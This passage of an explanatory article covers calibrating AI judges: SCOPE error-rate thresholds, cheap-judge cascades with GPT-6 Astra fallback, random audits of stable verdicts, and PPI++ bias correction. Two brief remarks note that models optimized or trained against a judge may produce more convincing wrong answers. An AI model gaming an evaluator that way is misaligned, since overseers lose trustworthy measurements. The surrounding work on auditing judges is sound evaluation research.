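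They also tried the loosest threshold at which the error rate on the calibration set met the target. With that threshold, GPT-4-turbo alone accepted about as many verdicts but met the target in only 47.5% of splits on TL;DR and 54.4% on Chatbot Arena. A threshold that barely meets the target on the calibration set will miss it on new items about half the time.

*SCOPE* uses a simpler rule. Badshah and colleagues choose the loosest threshold at which

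(errors + 1) / accepted verdicts ≤ target error rate.

The extra error allows for the next verdict being wrong. With 27 errors in 300, the left side is 9.3%, so this threshold meets a 10% target, although it failed the stricter test above.

The rule is more lenient because it is designed to control the error rate on average over calibration sets, so the threshold from any one set can miss the target. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety comparisons, the error rate among Qwen2.5 7B's accepted verdicts averaged 9.5% across random splits, with a standard deviation of 3.9 points, so it must have exceeded 10% on many of them.

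The proof that the average stays below the target also has a gap. It treats a new item as interchangeable with the calibration items, even though the threshold was fitted only to the calibration items. Suppose the target is 10%, and a judge is wrong on 12% of items and has an uncertainty score unrelated to its errors. Whatever the threshold, 12% of accepted verdicts will be wrong on average, so the rule should accept none. But there is a 28% chance (0.88¹⁰) that the judge is right on all ten of the calibration items with the lowest uncertainty. In that case (0 + 1)/10 meets the target, so the rule will sometimes accept verdicts from this judge.

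This may matter little when the score is informative. In the main experiments, the average error rate among accepted verdicts was between 9.7% and 9.9%. The table shows the share of verdicts that Badshah and colleagues could accept with a 10% target:

| Judge | MT-Bench | RewardBench | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.6% | 59.4% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 50.4% | 89.2% | 46.6% |
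| Qwen2.5 32B | 50.2% | 98.3% | 55.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54.3% | 93.5% | 58.3% |

A threshold can limit a weak judge's error rate, but mostly by rejecting its verdicts. On JudgeBench, coverage (the share of verdicts accepted) fell to 2.3% for the 7B model and 11.4% for the 14B model.

### Labels, and items like the labeled ones

Both methods need labels. For *SCOPE*, about 200 gave most of the coverage that 1,000 did, but they had to be accurate. When Badshah and colleagues reversed 10% of the calibration labels at random, Llama's coverage on RewardBench fell from 93% to 14%. Even a perfect judge would appear wrong 10% of the time against those labels, which already reaches the allowed error rate. Random mistakes in the labels therefore make the method too cautious. Labels that share the judge's mistakes would make it too lenient, because those mistakes would count as correct verdicts.

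Both methods also assume that new items resemble the calibration items. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation of this assumption by calibrating on answers from one group of chatbots and judging answers from another. Their method still met its targets in more than 90% of splits.

Changing the benchmark moved the error rate further from its target. When Badshah and colleagues set the threshold on RewardBench and used it on MT-Bench or Chatbot Arena, 15–20% of accepted verdicts were wrong, against a target of 10%. In the other direction, the error rate was only 4–7%, so the threshold rejected many verdicts it could have accepted.

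Optimizing outputs against the judge also breaks this assumption, so a guarantee calibrated on the original outputs would no longer apply.

### A cheap judge with an expensive fallback

Li and colleagues combined JEV with GPT-6 Astra in a *cascade*. JEV judged each pair in both orders. If its averaged confidence reached the threshold, its verdict was final. Otherwise, GPT-6 Astra judged the pair independently.

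They used 96 labeled pairs to choose the threshold that accepted the most JEV verdicts while keeping the cascade's accuracy no more than two percentage points below GPT-6 Astra's. They then applied that threshold, 0.9, unchanged to 1,610 other pairs.

| Held-out pairs | Escalated | JEV's errors among them | JEV alone | Cascade | GPT-6 Astra alone | Cost relative to GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
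| RewardBench (1,340) | 24.8% | 82% | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 27% |
| JudgeBench (270) | 64.8% | 90% | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 67% |
| All (1,610) | 31.5% | 85% | 90.9% | 93.4% | 92.5% | 41% |

The cascade cost less than half as much as its fallback, GPT-6 Astra, and was slightly more accurate because JEV was right on some RewardBench pairs that GPT-6 Astra got wrong. About 22 of the 1,100 verdicts it accepted from JEV (2%) were still wrong, and errors also remained on escalated pairs where GPT-6 Astra repeated JEV's mistake.

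Escalating only flipped pairs would have cost less but caught far fewer errors. JEV flips on about 5% of pairs, and these contain about a quarter of its errors. The confidence threshold escalated six times as many pairs and caught more than three times as many errors.

The same procedure failed for several other combinations. The last two columns below show each cascade's accuracy minus its fallback's, in percentage points:

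| First judge | Fallback | Threshold | JudgeBench pairs escalated | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | GPT-6 Astra | 0.9 | 65% | +1.3 | −0.7 |
| JEV | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.7 | 29% | +0.8 | −4.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-6 Astra | 0.6 | 20% | +0.5 | −4.4 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | GPT-6 Astra | 0.7 | 37% | +1.2 | −7.4 |
| Skywork V2 8B | GPT-6 Astra | score gap of 4 | 66% | +2.8 | −6.7 |

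All five met the two-point limit on the 96 pairs used to choose the threshold, but only 32 of those pairs came from JudgeBench. The easier RewardBench pairs largely determined the thresholds, which let through too many errors on JudgeBench. The totals would have hidden this because most of the test pairs also came from RewardBench.

A more cautious rule leaves room for the small number of labels. For each labeled pair, let *d* be 1 if only the cascade is right, −1 if only the fallback is right, and 0 otherwise. The rule accepts a threshold only if

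mean of *d* − 1.645 × (standard deviation of *d*) / √*n* ≥ −0.02.

In simulations with different sets of labeled pairs, the original rule's threshold lost more than two points 40–50% of the time, regardless of the number of labels. With about 100 labels, the cautious rule's threshold lost that much about 5% of the time. Using separate thresholds for RewardBench and JudgeBench lowered this rate to under 1%.

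Li and colleagues then tested the cautious rule on two new sets of pairs, with 100 labels for each. The rule gave thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99. On the remaining 570 pairs, the cascade matched GPT-6 Astra's accuracy of 90.2%, compared with 76.1% for JEV alone. But it escalated 74% of those pairs, so it saved only a quarter of the cost.

### Auditing the stable verdicts

A cascade accepts confident verdicts without further checks, just as a swap test accepts verdicts that don't flip. The calibration labels give some idea of how many accepted verdicts are wrong, but only if the new items are similar to the calibration items. We have to check some of the accepted verdicts on the new items to find out how often they are wrong.

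Suppose a judge gives 1,000 verdicts, and 100 of them flip when the answers are swapped. About half of the flipped verdicts, or 50, are wrong. If 5% of the 900 stable verdicts are also wrong, they contain another 45 errors. A person who checks only the flipped verdicts can correct about 50 errors but won't learn how many of the stable verdicts are wrong.

A random sample of the stable verdicts can settle this. If the true error rate is *e*, the chance of finding no errors in a sample of *m* is (1 − *e*)^*m*. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound with 95% confidence:

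*e* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*m*), which is roughly 3/*m*.

For 60 verdicts without an error, the bound is 4.9%. In this example, where the true rate is 5%, we would expect to find about three errors, and would find none only about 5% of the time. The table shows how the bound depends on the result:

| Stable verdicts checked | Errors found | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 60 | 1 | 7.7% |
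| 60 | 3 | 12.4% |
| 150 | 0 | 2.0% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |

The sample of stable verdicts has to be random. Checking those with the lowest confidence is a good way to find more errors, but it reveals little about errors among the confident ones. The person checking should decide before seeing the judge's verdict or explanation, since a convincing mistake could mislead them too. A second AI judge is a poor substitute for a person because it may share the errors that the audit is meant to find.

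### Estimating the total error

To estimate the total number of errors, we scale each sample up to the size of its group and add the results:

total errors = flipped items × share wrong among those checked + stable items × share wrong among those checked.

If we check all 100 flipped verdicts and find 50 errors, then check 60 of the 900 stable verdicts and find three, we estimate 50 + 900 × 3/60 = 95 errors, or 9.5% of all 1,000 verdicts. Pooling the samples would give 53 errors in 160 checks, or 33%, which is too high because flips make up most of the sample but only a tenth of the verdicts.

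The estimate is still rough. With three errors in 60, the 95% confidence interval for the true error rate runs from 1% to 14%, so the total could be between about 59 and 175. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the stable verdicts, since we checked every flip.

The best way to divide the checks depends on whether the aim is to repair errors or to count them. Here are three ways to spend 160 checks on the same 1,000 verdicts:

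| Checks | Errors we expect to repair | Standard error of the estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 flips and 60 stable verdicts | 53 | 24 |
| 33 flips and 127 stable verdicts | 23 | 18 |
| 160 verdicts at random | 15 | 21 |

Checking every flip repairs by far the most errors but gives the least precise estimate of the total. The second row is close to the best division for estimating the total. It allocates checks in proportion to each group's size times the standard deviation of its errors, so most checks go to the stable verdicts.

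### Why old labels may not work for a new model

Someone who uses a judge to measure a model's accuracy may want to correct the result instead of counting the judge's errors. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examines when this works. Suppose the judge accepts a share *q*₁ of right answers and rejects a share *q*₀ of wrong ones. If it accepts a share *p* of all answers, the corrected accuracy is

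(*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1).

For example, a judge that accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones will accept 60% of a model's answers if the model is right half the time. The correction gives (0.6 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 50%, the true accuracy.

Measuring *q*₀ and *q*₁ once and reusing them for every model can make equally accurate models appear to differ. Suppose a second model is also right half the time but writes more convincing wrong answers, so the judge rejects only 50% of them. The judge then accepts 70% of the second model's answers, and the old correction estimates its accuracy at 67% instead of 50%. Training a model against the judge could make its wrong answers more convincing.

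Fiedler shows that the bias from reusing these values grows as the denominator shrinks. This denominator, called Youden's *J*, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. On biology questions, Mistral Large had a *J* of 0.38 when it judged Qwen 2.5 7B's answers, but only 0.09 when it judged Gemma 3 12B's. In one of the study's comparisons, using shared values gave a confident result in favor of the less accurate model.

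A method called PPI++ uses a separate labeled sample for each model:

accuracy = share right in the labeled sample + λ × (share the judge accepts overall − share it accepts in the labeled sample).

The weight λ depends on how well the judge's verdicts predict the labels. If the verdicts are uninformative, λ is close to zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the labels. In Fiedler's simulations, the confidence intervals from this method contained the true difference between two models about as often as they should, even with a poor judge.

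Reusing old labels is safe only if the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on the new model's answers, and checking this requires new labels. Fiedler recommends measuring *J* separately for each model before using the same correction for them. If the difference in *J* is not statistically significant, the samples may still be too small to detect a difference that matters.
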